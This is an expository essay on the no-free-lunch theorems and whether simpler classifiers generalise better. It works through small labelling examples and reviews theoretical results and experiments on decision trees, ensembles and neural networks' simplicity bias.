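The no-free-lunch theorems are results from the 1990s about how well a learning method can do on objects outside its training data. People often summarise them as showing that all learning algorithms are equally good on average. If that were true without qualification, preferring the simplest classifier would be no better than preferring the most complex one.

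### The three-attribute case

The five training examples leave out three objects, 011, 101 and 110, which can be labelled in eight ways. h1 gives them the labels 0, 1 and 1. It gets all three right under one of the eight labellings, two right under three, one right under another three, and none right under the last. If the eight count equally, its average is

(1 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 8 = 1.5

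h2 and h3 also average 1.5, and so does any other way of labelling the three objects. The eight labellings split evenly on each unseen object, so either answer is right half the time. A learner who picked the longest rule that fits would do as well as one who picked the shortest. So would a learner who ignored the training data, since only unseen objects count here.

### The theorems of Wolpert and Schaffer

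Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version. It makes five assumptions:

- There are finitely many objects and labels.
- A learning algorithm is a fixed procedure that turns training data into a classifier.
- Only errors on objects outside the training data count, which Wolpert calls off-training-set error.
- The loss function is the 0-1 loss or one with a similar symmetry.
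- The average gives equal weight to every possible way of labelling the objects.

The objects can come from any distribution. Under these assumptions, every algorithm has the same expected error, which is 1/2 when there are two labels. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains that the result also covers noisy labels. The average is then over every possible probability that an object has the label 1.

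The computer scientist Cullen Schaffer published a version of the no-free-lunch theorem in 1994 and called it a conservation law for generalisation performance. If we score a learner by how far its accuracy exceeds chance, its gains in some situations exactly cancel its losses in others.

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to contradict the Occam bound, which holds for every distribution. Wolpert warns in his abstract that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large training set do not together make a low off-training-set error probable.

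Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, traces the difference to what each result holds fixed. The usual guarantees fix the correct rule and average over possible training data, but a learner has one set of training data and doesn't know the correct rule. Suppose a fair coin determined the label of every object. With forty attributes, the chance that even one template would fit 1,000 such labels is about 1 in 10^282. The Occam bound would still hold, because it covers only templates that fit, and practically none ever would. But if one did fit by a fluke, it would be wrong on about half the unseen objects. A learner who trusts a template because it fits therefore has to believe that labels aren't random in this way.

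### The theorem needs a loss function too

Wolpert's exact condition is that the loss function must be homogeneous. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, restates this to mean that, for each possible size of loss, the same number of possible true labels would produce it whatever the prediction. The 0-1 loss satisfies this, since either prediction has a loss of 0 under one label and 1 under the other.

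With the mushroom losses from earlier (10 for calling a poisonous mushroom safe, 1 for throwing away a safe one), the loss averaged over the two possible labels depends on the answer. It is 5 for "safe" and 0.5 for "poisonous". The table gives the average total loss on the three unseen objects, with all eight labellings weighted equally as before.

| Classifier | Labels of 011, 101, 110 | 0-1 loss | If 1 means "poisonous" | If 1 means "safe to eat" |
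|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 10.5 |
| h2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 10.5 |
| h3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Label all three 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 15 |

The claim that all classifiers are equally good on average assumes that all errors are equally bad. If some errors are worse than others, some classifiers are better than others even in a world where nothing can be learned. The best classifier there always gives the cautious answer. Its advantage comes from avoiding the worse errors and has nothing to do with simplicity.

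Squared error also breaks the tie. A learner that answers 1/2 for an unseen object has a squared error of 0.25 whichever label is correct, so its total for three objects is always 0.75. h1, h2 and h3 answer only 0 or 1, and their average total is 1.5. Wolpert's companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), is about such differences. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert says that even under these loss functions an algorithm does no better on average than a randomised version of itself. Cautious answers have the advantage whether or not the learner has used the data well.

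Absolute error is a case in between. An answer of *p* has a loss of *p* if the label is 0 and 1 − *p* if it is 1, and these two losses add up to 1 for every *p*. Schurz calls such losses weakly homogeneous. All learners then have the same average loss, but the total loss on the three objects is always exactly 1.5 for a learner who answers 1/2 each time, while for h1 it can be anything from 0 to 3.

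### What the equal weighting assumes

Weighting all labellings equally treats each unseen label as a fair coin toss, so training data gives no information about it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a sequence that starts with a million 1s. Under equal weighting, the next element is still as likely to be 0 as 1. The essay *Inductive Bias* points out that a learner with this prior never learns anything, not even anything wrong. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who concluded that the uniform distribution defines a universe "in which learning is impossible".

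Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving other results, and doesn't claim that it matches the real world. He argues that showing the real distribution to be non-uniform wouldn't by itself be enough to determine which algorithm to use. He also averages over all possible probability distributions, instead of over labellings, and finds the same tie.

Schurz replies that this is the same assumption one level up. In the three-attribute example, averaging over every prior on the 256 classifiers gives each classifier a weight of 1/256, which is the uniform prior again. His reply is right, but his illustration is less convincing. He notes that if an event's probability could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, its average probability is 1/2. That is true for the first trial, but if the same unknown probability governs a whole series and the event occurs in each of the first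 ten trials, the chance that it occurs in the next is 11/12, so this kind of averaging does allow learning. The effect of spreading probability evenly depends on what one spreads it over, as with simplicity priors.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert's critics conceded too much by trying to show that the world is regular. In their view, Wolpert should justify the uniform distribution, and he hasn't. They accept a weaker theorem that involves no average: for every algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In the textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, if the training data cover at most half the objects, every learner has an expected risk of at least about 1/4 under some distribution for which another learner's risk is zero.

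In the small example, if the correct labels for the three unseen objects are 1, 0 and 0, a learner who returns h1 gets all three wrong, while one who returns those labels gets all three right. The weaker theorem is hard to dispute, and it rules out any claim that choosing the simplest rule works in every possible situation.

### Algorithms that take a model as input

Wolpert gives the example of two scientists who choose from the same list of learning algorithms. One uses cross-validation, which picks the algorithm with the lowest error on held-back data. The other uses "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one with the highest. By the theorem, the second scientist does as well on average as the first. Wolpert admits that it is hard to imagine any scientist preferring the second method.

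Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, such as a hypothesis class or a list of candidates. The model contains the inductive bias, and the reasonable demand on the algorithm is that it do as well as possible relative to the model it gets. Cross-validation meets this demand. With *m* held-back examples and N candidates, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every candidate's held-back error understates its risk by at most

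√( (ln N + ln 1/δ) / 2*m* )

For 100 million candidates, 20,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this is 2.4%. (Goldblum and colleagues, who use this example, give 3.4%, which is what the formula gives without the 2.) The candidate with the lowest held-back error is therefore almost as good as the best on the list. Anti-cross-validation has no such guarantee and tends to choose a candidate close to the worst.

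Two candidate rules, "always 0" and "always 1", applied to the eight objects, are enough to show how this is consistent with the tie. These rules need no training, so cross-validation returns the label that is more common among the five examples, and anti-cross-validation returns the other one. The table groups all 256 labellings by how many objects have each label. The last column is the average over every choice of five training objects.

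| Split of the eight labels | Labellings | Cross-validation's lead, in unseen objects labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 0 | 2 | +3.00 |
| 7 to 1 | 16 | +2.25 |
| 6 to 2 | 56 | +1.50 |
| 5 to 3 | 112 | −0.32 |
| 4 to 4 | 70 | −1.29 |

The leads add up to zero when weighted by the number of labellings, as the theorem requires. Cross-validation is behind in 182 of the 256 labellings, but when it is ahead, its margin is larger. When the labels split evenly, it falls behind because a majority of 1s among the examples leaves a majority of 0s among the other objects.

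This effect almost disappears when there are many objects. With forty attributes, 1,000 examples and an exactly even split, anti-cross-validation gains about one object in forty billion. If 90% of the objects have the same label, cross-validation is ahead by 80 percentage points. So cross-validation wins in far fewer cases than anti-cross-validation, but by much larger amounts. Wolpert noted in the working paper that cross-validation may have the better worst case, and in 2020 he suggested that such head-to-head comparisons might eventually provide a rationale for cross-validation.

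This reply defends cross-validation well, but it doesn't help much with simplicity. It applies once someone has supplied a model, and if a list contains both h1 and h2, cross-validation can't separate them on the five examples, since both fit. Sterkenburg and Grünwald would probably accept this. They favour a local view of induction, which justifies methods by assumptions about particular subjects and doesn't need a general principle that the world is friendly to induction.

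### A universal prior in place of the uniform one

Another reply is that the average should not be uniform. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) replace the uniform weights with a normalised version of Solomonoff's prior, which gives more weight to labellings that a short program can print. They prove that some algorithm then has an expected error below 1/2 on the unseen objects. The result requires noiseless binary labels, a fixed number of unseen objects, and a large enough total number of objects.

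Lattimore and Hutter's algorithm predicts 1 for every unseen object if all the training labels are 1. Otherwise it uses whichever constant prediction has the lower expected error, which is never worse than chance. The gain over chance comes from the labelling that consists entirely of 1s, because its prior probability stays above some fixed level however many objects there are. The guaranteed gain is about half that level, so a level of 1% would reduce the error from 50% to roughly 49.5%. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "unfortunately extremely weak".

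Their second theorem is more useful. It concerns an algorithm that returns the simplest labelling of all the objects that agrees with the training data. If the correct labelling has a complexity of K bits and the training data are a small random sample of a very large set, the error on unseen objects is at most about

2K / (number of training examples)

The proof works by compression. The returned labelling and the correct one agree on every training object. If they disagreed on many other objects, short descriptions of both labellings would narrow down which objects were in the training data, and so give a short description of that choice. But a random choice of training objects can't be described that briefly, so the disagreements must be few.

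For K = 100 and 10,000 examples, the limit is 2%. But the formula omits some constants, which Lattimore and Hutter estimate at around 100 to 500 bits each. Including two of them raises the limit to 4–12%, or to 40–120% with only 1,000 examples.

The random sample is essential. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of sixteen four-digit objects whose correct label is their first digit. If the training data are the eight objects that start with 0, the simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong about the other eight. The algorithm is also incomputable, although they suggest that ordinary compression software could approximate it.

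Wolpert replies that this work assumes a particular prior and is therefore completely consistent with his theorems. This is true of the first result. The second doesn't average over a prior, but its error limit is informative only if K is small. For nearly every labelling of a trillion objects, K is about a trillion bits and the limit is far above 100%. K also depends on the choice of universal machine. Lattimore and Hutter expect this choice not to matter much for natural machines when there are more than about a thousand objects. That may be true of the error limit, but it doesn't determine whether h1 or h2 counts as simpler.

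### Are real problems simple?

Goldblum and colleagues try to answer with evidence about actual data. They start with their own version of the no-free-lunch theorem. Any classifier that predicts labels better than chance can also be used to compress them, as in minimum description length. Random labels are almost always incompressible, so the bits saved on the labels can't exceed the length of the classifier by much. For example, if a million binary labels are random, a classifier of 100,000 bits will almost certainly need at least 0.9 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for guessing. The theorem therefore rules out useful learning on random labels, but it doesn't prevent learning when the labels are compressible.

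They then checked whether real data are compressible. The compression program bzip2 reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 MB and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 GB. After random shuffling, the same data compressed only to 837 MB and 9.69 GB, so the savings came largely from the order of the data and not just from wasteful storage. This rules out uniformly random data, but the test covered the objects being classified, and the no-free-lunch theorems are about their labels.

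In their next test, which did concern labels, they trained small neural networks on data tables whose classes were equally common and on two standard sets of labelled images. They then added up the bits needed to encode the compressed network, the labels once the network is known, and about 2.5 KB of program code. For most of the tables and both image sets, the total was well below the length of a plain list of the labels.

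They also gave tables of data to a convolutional network, a type designed for images, by turning each column into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relation, but the network still did well on tasks such as predicting clicks and airline delays. An error bound based on the network's compressed size also came close to its actual error. This is their best evidence that a single preference for short descriptions works across unrelated subjects.

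The remaining experiments tested the biases of language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, assigned probabilities to number sequences generated by small formulas using the number 2, the position in the sequence, addition, multiplication and integer division. The probability of a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and larger versions of the model gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

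GPT-3 had already learned from a huge amount of text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. They used it to generate a million strings of ten binary symbols and measured each string's complexity by the length of the block it repeats. Strings with short blocks were exponentially more common. The untrained model could also predict the next symbol of such strings better than chance, although any predictor is right exactly half the time when averaged over all 1,024 possible strings.

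They conclude that real problems share enough simple structure for one flexible learner that prefers simplicity to handle many of them. In one demonstration, they penalised the higher powers in a high-degree polynomial. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce, and at least as well as an ordinary high-degree polynomial when data were plentiful.

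These experiments are good evidence that the uniform average doesn't describe the problems people work on. But this shows little about how simple those problems are, since a labelling can be far from random and still take thousands of bits to describe. The data sets may also be unrepresentative, because people seldom publish a labelled collection unless they expect something to predict the labels. None of the experiments compares two short rules that fit the same data, so they don't show that the shorter one is more often right.

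### What the choice between h1 and h2 depends on

An assumption about the world is unavoidable here. Wolpert, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, had already argued that even trusting a classifier because it fits the training data presupposes something about the physical universe. His later inner-product formula makes the assumption explicit. A learner's expected score, given the data, is

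Σ P(learner returns *h*) × P(*f* is correct) × score of *h* when *f* is correct

where the sum runs over all pairs of classifiers *h* and *f*. The first factor describes the learner and the second describes the world, so a learner does well if it tends to return the classifiers that tend to be correct.

For the three-attribute example, suppose that h1 is correct with probability *q*, that h2 is correct with probability *r*, and that otherwise all eight labellings of the unseen objects are equally likely. Each of the two rules gets one object right when the other is correct. The expected numbers right are then

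- h1: 1.5 + 1.5*q* − 0.5*r*
- h2: 1.5 + 1.5*r* − 0.5*q*

The difference is 2(*q* − *r*), so h1 is better exactly when *q* is larger than *r*. A learner who prefers h1 because it is one letter long assumes that correct rules are more often short in the language of *a* than in the language of *a′*.

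## Whether simpler classifiers make fewer errors in experiments

Whether correct rules tend to be short is partly an empirical question. To test it, an experimenter can train classifiers of different complexity on part of the data from real problems and count their errors on the rest. In 1986 Ross Quinlan, who wrote some of the best-known programs for learning decision trees, claimed that if two trees both fit the training data, the simpler one should label more new objects correctly. By the early 1990s other researchers had begun to test such claims.

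In 1999 Domingos distinguished two meanings of "prefer the simpler classifier". The first is that if two classifiers have the same risk, the simpler one is better because simplicity is desirable in itself. He accepted this as a preference for classifiers that people can understand. The second is that if two classifiers have the same training error, the simpler one probably has the lower risk. He rejected this both as a universal principle and as a rule of thumb. Only the second claim is about which classifier makes fewer errors, so it is the one that experiments can test. In all the tests below, the training and test objects come from the same source.

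### Every decision tree that fits

Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, used problems so small that a computer could build every decision tree that fits the training data, excluding trees with tests that don't separate any of the training objects. In their main experiment, the objects have five binary attributes, so there are 32 possible objects. The correct label is 1 if A and B are both present, or if X, Y and Z all are. The smallest tree for this rule has eight tests. In each of 100 trials, they drew 20 objects at random as training data, built every tree that fit them, and measured each tree's errors on the other 12.

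The smallest trees were not the most accurate. Trees with five tests made fewer errors on average than trees with four, and trees with seven made fewer than trees with six. The average error then rose steadily as the trees grew from seven tests to sixteen. The pattern stayed the same when Murphy and Pazzani discarded training sets with an unusual mix of labels or attributes.

Part of this result follows from the choice of rule. A tree with fewer than eight tests can't express the correct rule, so it must misclassify at least one object. In one version of the experiment, the training data were 31 of the 32 objects. Any tree with fewer than eight tests that fits all 31 must misclassify the last one, so its test error is 100%. When the correct rule was a single attribute, or two attributes joined by "and", the smallest trees were the most accurate.

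Murphy and Pazzani also compared pairs of fitting trees of different sizes in 1,000 trials. The smaller tree was more often the more accurate one, and its advantage usually grew with the difference in size. This is compatible with the averages, because most fitting trees are large. A typical trial had about 117 fitting trees with seven tests and about 5,069 with thirteen, so a random pair usually includes a tree from the range where extra tests reduce accuracy. On this problem, it therefore makes sense to choose the smaller of two random trees, but not to search for the smallest tree of all.

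### Adding branches without changing the training labels

*Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (Webb, 1996) compares pairs of trees that agree on the label of every training object. Quinlan's program C4.5 produced the smaller tree in each pair. Webb's program C4.5X produced the larger one by adding branches to the finished C4.5 tree, but only where there are no training objects.

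In his illustration, the objects have two numerical attributes, A and B. The three training objects labeled 1 all have A at or below 5, and the seven labeled 0 all have A above 5. C4.5 stops after a single test and labels everything with A at or below 5 as 1. But the five training objects with B above 5 are all labeled 0, and none of them has A at or below 5. A new object with A at or below 5 and B above 5 would therefore resemble the three 1s in its value of A and these five 0s in its value of B.

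Webb assumes that similar objects tend to have the same label. If P of the T training objects in a region have a certain label, he scores the evidence for that label as

(P + 1) / (T + 2)

Five out of five scores 6/7, which is higher than the 4/5 for three out of three, so C4.5X adds a test of B and changes the corner's label to 0.

Webb used thirteen public data sets, most of them medical, and split each one at random 100 times into 80% training data and 20% test data. For each split, C4.5 produced a full tree and a pruned one (with some branches removed to simplify it), and C4.5X extended both. The larger trees were significantly more accurate in 15 of the 26 comparisons (two per data set) and significantly less accurate in two. Most trees grew by about half. The table gives the average accuracy for four of the data sets, with the average number of nodes (tests and labels) in brackets.

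| Data set | Full tree | Full tree plus branches | Pruned tree | Pruned tree plus branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, Cleveland | 72.8% (67) | 74.4% (100) | 74.1% (45) | 74.8% (68) |
| Heart disease, Hungary | 77.0% (62) | 77.4% (95) | 79.2% (27) | 79.4% (41) |
| Credit rating | 82.2% (118) | 83.0% (178) | 84.1% (51) | 84.6% (78) |
| Diabetes | 70.2% (165) | 71.3% (239) | 72.2% (112) | 72.8% (164) |

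The gains are small. The largest is 1.6 percentage points, for the full trees on the Cleveland data. Both losses were on one set of thyroid records, where accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.46%. Because the 100 splits of a data set reuse the same objects, the significance tests overstate the certainty of the smaller differences.

The same tables also contain evidence for smaller trees. Pruning raised the average accuracy of C4.5's trees on nine of the thirteen data sets and lowered it on one. It helped more than the extra branches did on all but the first of the four data sets in the table. However, pruning can change the labels a tree gives to training objects, so it doesn't test the claim about trees that agree on all of those labels. On the diabetes data, the number of nodes can't explain the difference in accuracy between the full trees (70.2%) and the pruned trees with extra branches (72.8%),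 because the two kinds of tree are almost exactly the same size.

Webb's experiment shows that a systematic method can beat the preference for smaller trees. It doesn't show that larger trees are better in general, because C4.5X adds a branch only when the training data support it. Murphy and Pazzani's results suggest that adding branches at random would usually reduce accuracy.

Webb also reviews earlier experiments. Robert Holte found in 1993 that very simple rules came within a few percentage points of complex trees on several public data sets, though they never did better. Webb found in 1994 that a classifier's generality predicted its accuracy better than its length did, which resembles the advantage of weak hypotheses in Bennett's experiment. Much like Domingos, Webb (1996) thinks simple hypotheses are often worth preferring because they are easier to understand, communicate and use,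 but not because they are more accurate.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of classifiers that vote on each object's label. Suppose three trees each mislabel 20% of objects and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two of the trees are wrong, which happens for 10.4% of objects. But the ensemble takes about three times as many bits to write down as one tree.

Boosting builds an ensemble by training simple classifiers one after another, each time giving more weight to the training examples that the last classifier got wrong. The ensemble labels an object by a weighted vote. In experiments in the 1990s, the test error of boosted ensembles often kept falling for many rounds, in some cases even after the ensemble classified every training example correctly. In those cases, the larger, later ensemble made fewer errors on new objects than the smaller, earlier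 one, although both had the same training error.

A defender of simplicity can reply that counting an ensemble's members overstates its complexity. If each of a thousand trees has a small weight, adding one more hardly changes any labels, and the whole ensemble may be less able to fit noise than one very large tree. This reply is reasonable, but it abandons description length as the measure of complexity. The new measure also has to be chosen before anyone knows which ensembles do well, or no result could count against the claim that simple classifiers are more accurate.

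Voting works because a single tree depends heavily on which objects happened to be in its training data, a sensitivity statisticians call variance. Chance features of the sample that cause errors in one tree often don't cause them in the others, so the errors tend to cancel out. According to *Decision tree grafting*, a page on Webb's website, his extra branches work in much the same way as bagging, which trains each voter on a different random sample of the training data.

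More complexity doesn't always improve accuracy either. Webb (1996), in *A heuristic covering algorithm has higher predictive accuracy than learning all rules*, reports that the extreme version of this approach, keeping every rule the learner can find, was less accurate than an ordinary search for a limited set of rules, despite growing evidence that some redundant rules help.

### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

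A neural network passes an object's attributes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable parameters called weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss on the training data, usually by stochastic gradient descent. Many networks have far more weights than training examples. If the number of parameters were a measure of complexity that predicted error, these networks should do very badly on new objects.

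*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) discusses the best-known evidence that simpler classifiers don't make fewer errors. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained networks on photographs whose labels they had replaced with random ones, and the networks fitted these labels by memorising them. But networks of the same kind did well on new photographs after training on the true labels. The number of parameters and the VC dimension of the class are the same in both cases, so neither can predict which network will generalise.

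Zhang and colleagues concluded that deep learning requires a new theory of generalisation. Wilson disagrees, and shows that a polynomial with terms up to *x*^150 can do the same thing. Write *w*_j for the coefficient of *x*^j. Training minimises

misfit to the data + Σ γ^j *w*_j², with γ greater than 1

The penalty grows with the power *j*, so the polynomial uses high powers only when low ones can't fit the data. The fitted polynomial is a line if the points lie on one, but it goes through every point even if they are pure noise. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, because it favors some classifiers without excluding any.

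Wilson's replacement for the parameter count is compressed size. He uses a version of the weighted Occam bound that allows for training errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of every classifier under the 0-1 loss is at most

training error + √( (L ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / 2*m* )

where L is the classifier's code length in bits and *m* is the number of examples. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term stays below ten percentage points only if the network fits into about 1,400 bits. A million weights stored in the usual way take tens of millions of bits, so the compression has to be extreme. Refined versions of the bound save bits by describing a whole range of good networks instead of one exact network. Wilson cites a result of this kind that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

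Compressed size can distinguish a network that has memorised random labels from one trained on the true labels, even when both have the same number of parameters, because the first has to store the random labels. But the error bound based on compressed size is only an upper limit, like the original Occam bound, so a less compressible network might have done just as well.

A second problem for parameter counts is double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its test error often falls, then rises, then falls again. The peak is near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit all the training data. Belkin and colleagues made the pattern famous in 2019, although Wilson traces it to a 1989 paper. He reproduces it in increasingly wide versions of an image network, and in a linear model whose features are noisy copies of the correct answer.

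In the linear model, when there are as many features as examples, normally only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and it has to reproduce all the noise. With more features, infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly, and the standard method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. That solution spreads the weight over many noisy copies, whose errors partly cancel. If each of 100 copies is typically off by 1 and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by only 0.1.

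Wilson follows earlier work in measuring the complexity of such models by their effective dimensionality:

Σ λ / (λ + α)

Each λ describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in one direction, and α is a constant. A direction in which the data firmly determine the weights adds almost 1 to the sum, and a direction in which the weights can change with little effect on the loss adds almost 0. With α = 1 and λ values of 100, 10 and 0.1, a model with three parameters has an effective dimensionality of about 2. In both of Wilson's examples, the effective dimensionality rises until the model can fit the data exactly, then falls together with the test error.

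However, effective dimensionality depends on how one writes the model down. Wilson acknowledges that rescaling the weights can change effective dimensionality without changing the classifier, so one can easily construct cases where it fails to predict error. This is another form of the problem of a, a′ and the choice of language.

The shape of the error curve isn't fixed either. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the second descent to well-chosen inductive biases and mentions later work in which the curve can have any number of peaks, depending on the data and the learning method.

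### Random networks favour simple functions

Wilson mentions an experiment in which researchers drew a network's weights at random until it fit the data, instead of using gradient descent. The network still got competitive results on new objects. This suggests that most of the weight settings that fit the data also classify new objects well, at least on some problems. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) try to explain why in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

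Mingard and colleagues' main experiment is a larger version of the three-attribute example. The objects have seven attributes, so there are 128 objects and 2^128 possible classifiers, or about 3 × 10^38. They filled a ten-layer network with random weights and recorded the label it gave each object, repeating this 100 million times. The share of trials that produced a particular classifier is an estimate of its prior probability.

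Some classifiers came up often, and they were simple. If all classifiers had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. As a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, Mingard and colleagues wrote each classifier's 128 labels in a fixed order and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is based on how well a standard method could compress the list. A classifier's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity K, much as in a simplicity prior with weights of 2^(−K).

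Earlier work had already found this bias, but researchers couldn't change it by much, so they couldn't tell whether it was why networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues found that they could weaken it in networks with the tanh activation function by drawing the random initial weights from a wider distribution. They compared networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 with networks where it was 8. They trained both kinds on 64 of the 128 objects until there were no training errors, starting from 1,000 different sets of random weights, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 classifiers fit any such training set.

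When the correct rule was simple, the networks with the weaker bias toward simplicity made many more errors. The gap shrank as the correct rule became more complex, and for very complex rules both kinds of network did badly. A learner that picked at random among all the classifiers that fit the training data did no better than chance at any level of complexity.

Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias toward simplicity much stronger than in ordinary networks, so their experiment compares the usual bias with a weaker one and doesn't show that the usual strength is best. They expect that a stronger bias would eventually do harm, because the network would have difficulty finding complex rules when a task required them.

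Even for the networks with the weaker bias, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest classifiers were about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. This wasn't enough to outweigh the much larger number of complex classifiers. The number of classifiers with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. A slightly weaker bias can make a large difference to what a network learns. If the probability is proportional to 2^(−0.9K) instead, the total for each level grows as 2^(0.1K), so a network is 256 times as likely to produce a classifier of complexity 100 as one of complexity 20.

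Another test used 100 training examples and excluded every classifier above a chosen limit on complexity. If the limit was below the complexity of the correct rule, the networks usually couldn't fit the training data. The error was lowest when the limit equaled the complexity of the correct rule. Raising the limit further made the random learner steadily worse but had little effect on networks with the usual bias, which seldom used the additional classifiers.

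Changing the spread of the weights also changes other things about a network, such as how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the input. One of those could have caused the extra errors. To deal with this, Mingard and colleagues tried to predict how complex the trained networks would be, using only the prior and the data:

P(K, given *m* examples) is proportional to P(K) × (1 − error at K)^*m*

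P(K) is the probability that an untrained network has complexity K. The second factor is the chance that a classifier of that complexity fits *m* examples, which they calculated from the five most accurate classifiers they found at each level. The predictions were close to what training produced, for both kinds of network and for correct rules of different complexity. This is good evidence that the prior explains most of the difference, and that gradient descent adds relatively little on these small problems.

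They then trained similar networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. A wider spread of weights again led to more errors on new images. When they replaced 25% or 50% of the digits' training labels with wrong ones, which makes the labelling more complex, the networks with the stronger bias lost part of their advantage. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the only evidence here is that the pattern looks the same.

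The networks' preference still depends on language. A network processes its first input the same way whether that input is *a* or *a′*, so the recoding that swaps h1 and h2 would swap them for a network too. The experiments show that networks favour functions that are simple in terms of the inputs they receive. This preference works well on photographs partly because of what photographs are like and because people chose to describe them by their pixels.

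### Tasks where a weaker preference does better

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues looked for practical problems on which neural networks' usual preference for simple functions is too strong. Earlier work had found that this preference is largely due to ReLU, the activation function most networks use, which returns 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Teney and colleagues therefore had a program design a new activation function for each data set. The program's inner loop trains a network with a fixed activation function, and its outer loop adjusts that function to reduce errors on held-back data. The function consists of straight segments between about 50 movable points, so it can be smooth, jagged or wavy.

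The measure of complexity was total variation, which is the sum of every rise and fall in the network's output along a straight line from one training object to another. Outputs of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 have a total variation of 1, while outputs of 0, 1, 0 and 1 have a total variation of 3. The network's complexity is the average total variation over many pairs of training objects.

On four standard sets of labelled images, the new activation functions hardly improved on ReLU. When the program started from ReLU, it produced a slightly smoother curve, almost the same as one already in common use. Teney and colleagues conclude that the usual bias is close to the best available for classifying images. They suggest this is because researchers developed modern networks largely by trial and error on image problems.

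The result changed when the networks had to output a number instead of a category. Each network was trained with a squared-error loss to output 7 for a picture of a 7, and its answer was rounded to the nearest digit. ReLU networks did worse than before, the new activation functions clearly helped, and more complex networks were more accurate. A handwritten 4 can look a lot like a 9, so the output sometimes has to jump by five between two similar pictures, which a smooth function can't do. The images and correct answers were the same in both versions, so the best amount of simplicity depended on the form of the output and the training loss.

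They also tested 16 real tabular data sets, where a small change in a column such as the day of the week can change the correct label abruptly. ReLU networks usually did worse than decision trees on these. The new activation functions closed the gap, mostly by allowing sharper boundaries. But the most accurate level of complexity varied between data sets, and on some, simple functions were best and ReLU did well.

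Arithmetic gave the clearest failures of the usual bias. One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 27. ReLU networks often memorise the training examples for such tasks long before they do well on new ones, a delay known as grokking. A network with a learned activation function got there about ten times as fast. Over 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, a single activation function learned from all of them had an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. (Some of the networks with new activation functions later got worse with further training, which Teney and colleagues can't yet explain.)

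These tasks separate two measures of simplicity. The remainder after division is one of the simplest functions in the study by description length, because it takes only a few symbols to write, but it is complex by total variation, because its output repeatedly climbs and drops back to zero. Someone told only that networks prefer simple functions, who measured simplicity by formula length, would have expected ReLU networks to do well here.

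The program tuned the new activation functions to each data set, but nobody tuned ReLU, so some of the improvement might come from tuning alone. Tuning can't explain the whole difference, though, because it brought almost no improvement on image classification. Another limitation is that the networks were small and plain. Teney and colleagues don't dispute that a preference for simplicity works well on average, but they note that it is only one part of a network's inductive bias. On a data set of house number photographs, networks with the same total variation differed in accuracy depending on their activation function.

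Other recent work divides the problems more finely. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) doesn't treat image classification as a single kind of problem, and uses a measure based on frequencies to distinguish the role of simplicity in different types of image task. (Teney and colleagues also studied shortcuts, which matter mainly when conditions change.)

### Classifiers, classes and training methods

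The experiments with neural networks are mostly about training methods. Mingard and colleagues showed that one training method does better than another on simple problems and tends to produce simpler classifiers. It doesn't follow that simpler classifiers are better among those produced by the same method. In their experiment, the most common result of training with the usual bias was typically simpler than the correct rule, so someone who trained twice and kept the simpler result could easily end up with a classifier further from that rule. With the weaker bias, the results were typically more complex than the correct rule, so keeping the simpler one would be more sensible.

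Experiments support simple classes less than the theory might suggest. Sterkenburg recommends a class that is as simple as one's prior knowledge allows, because the guarantees for empirical risk minimisation require it. But Mingard and colleagues enlarged the class far beyond what the correct rule required with almost no increase in error, as long as the network kept its usual bias. Wilson's polynomial also belongs to a very rich class. A learner needs the protection of a small class much less when it has a suitable preference among the classifiers that fit the data.

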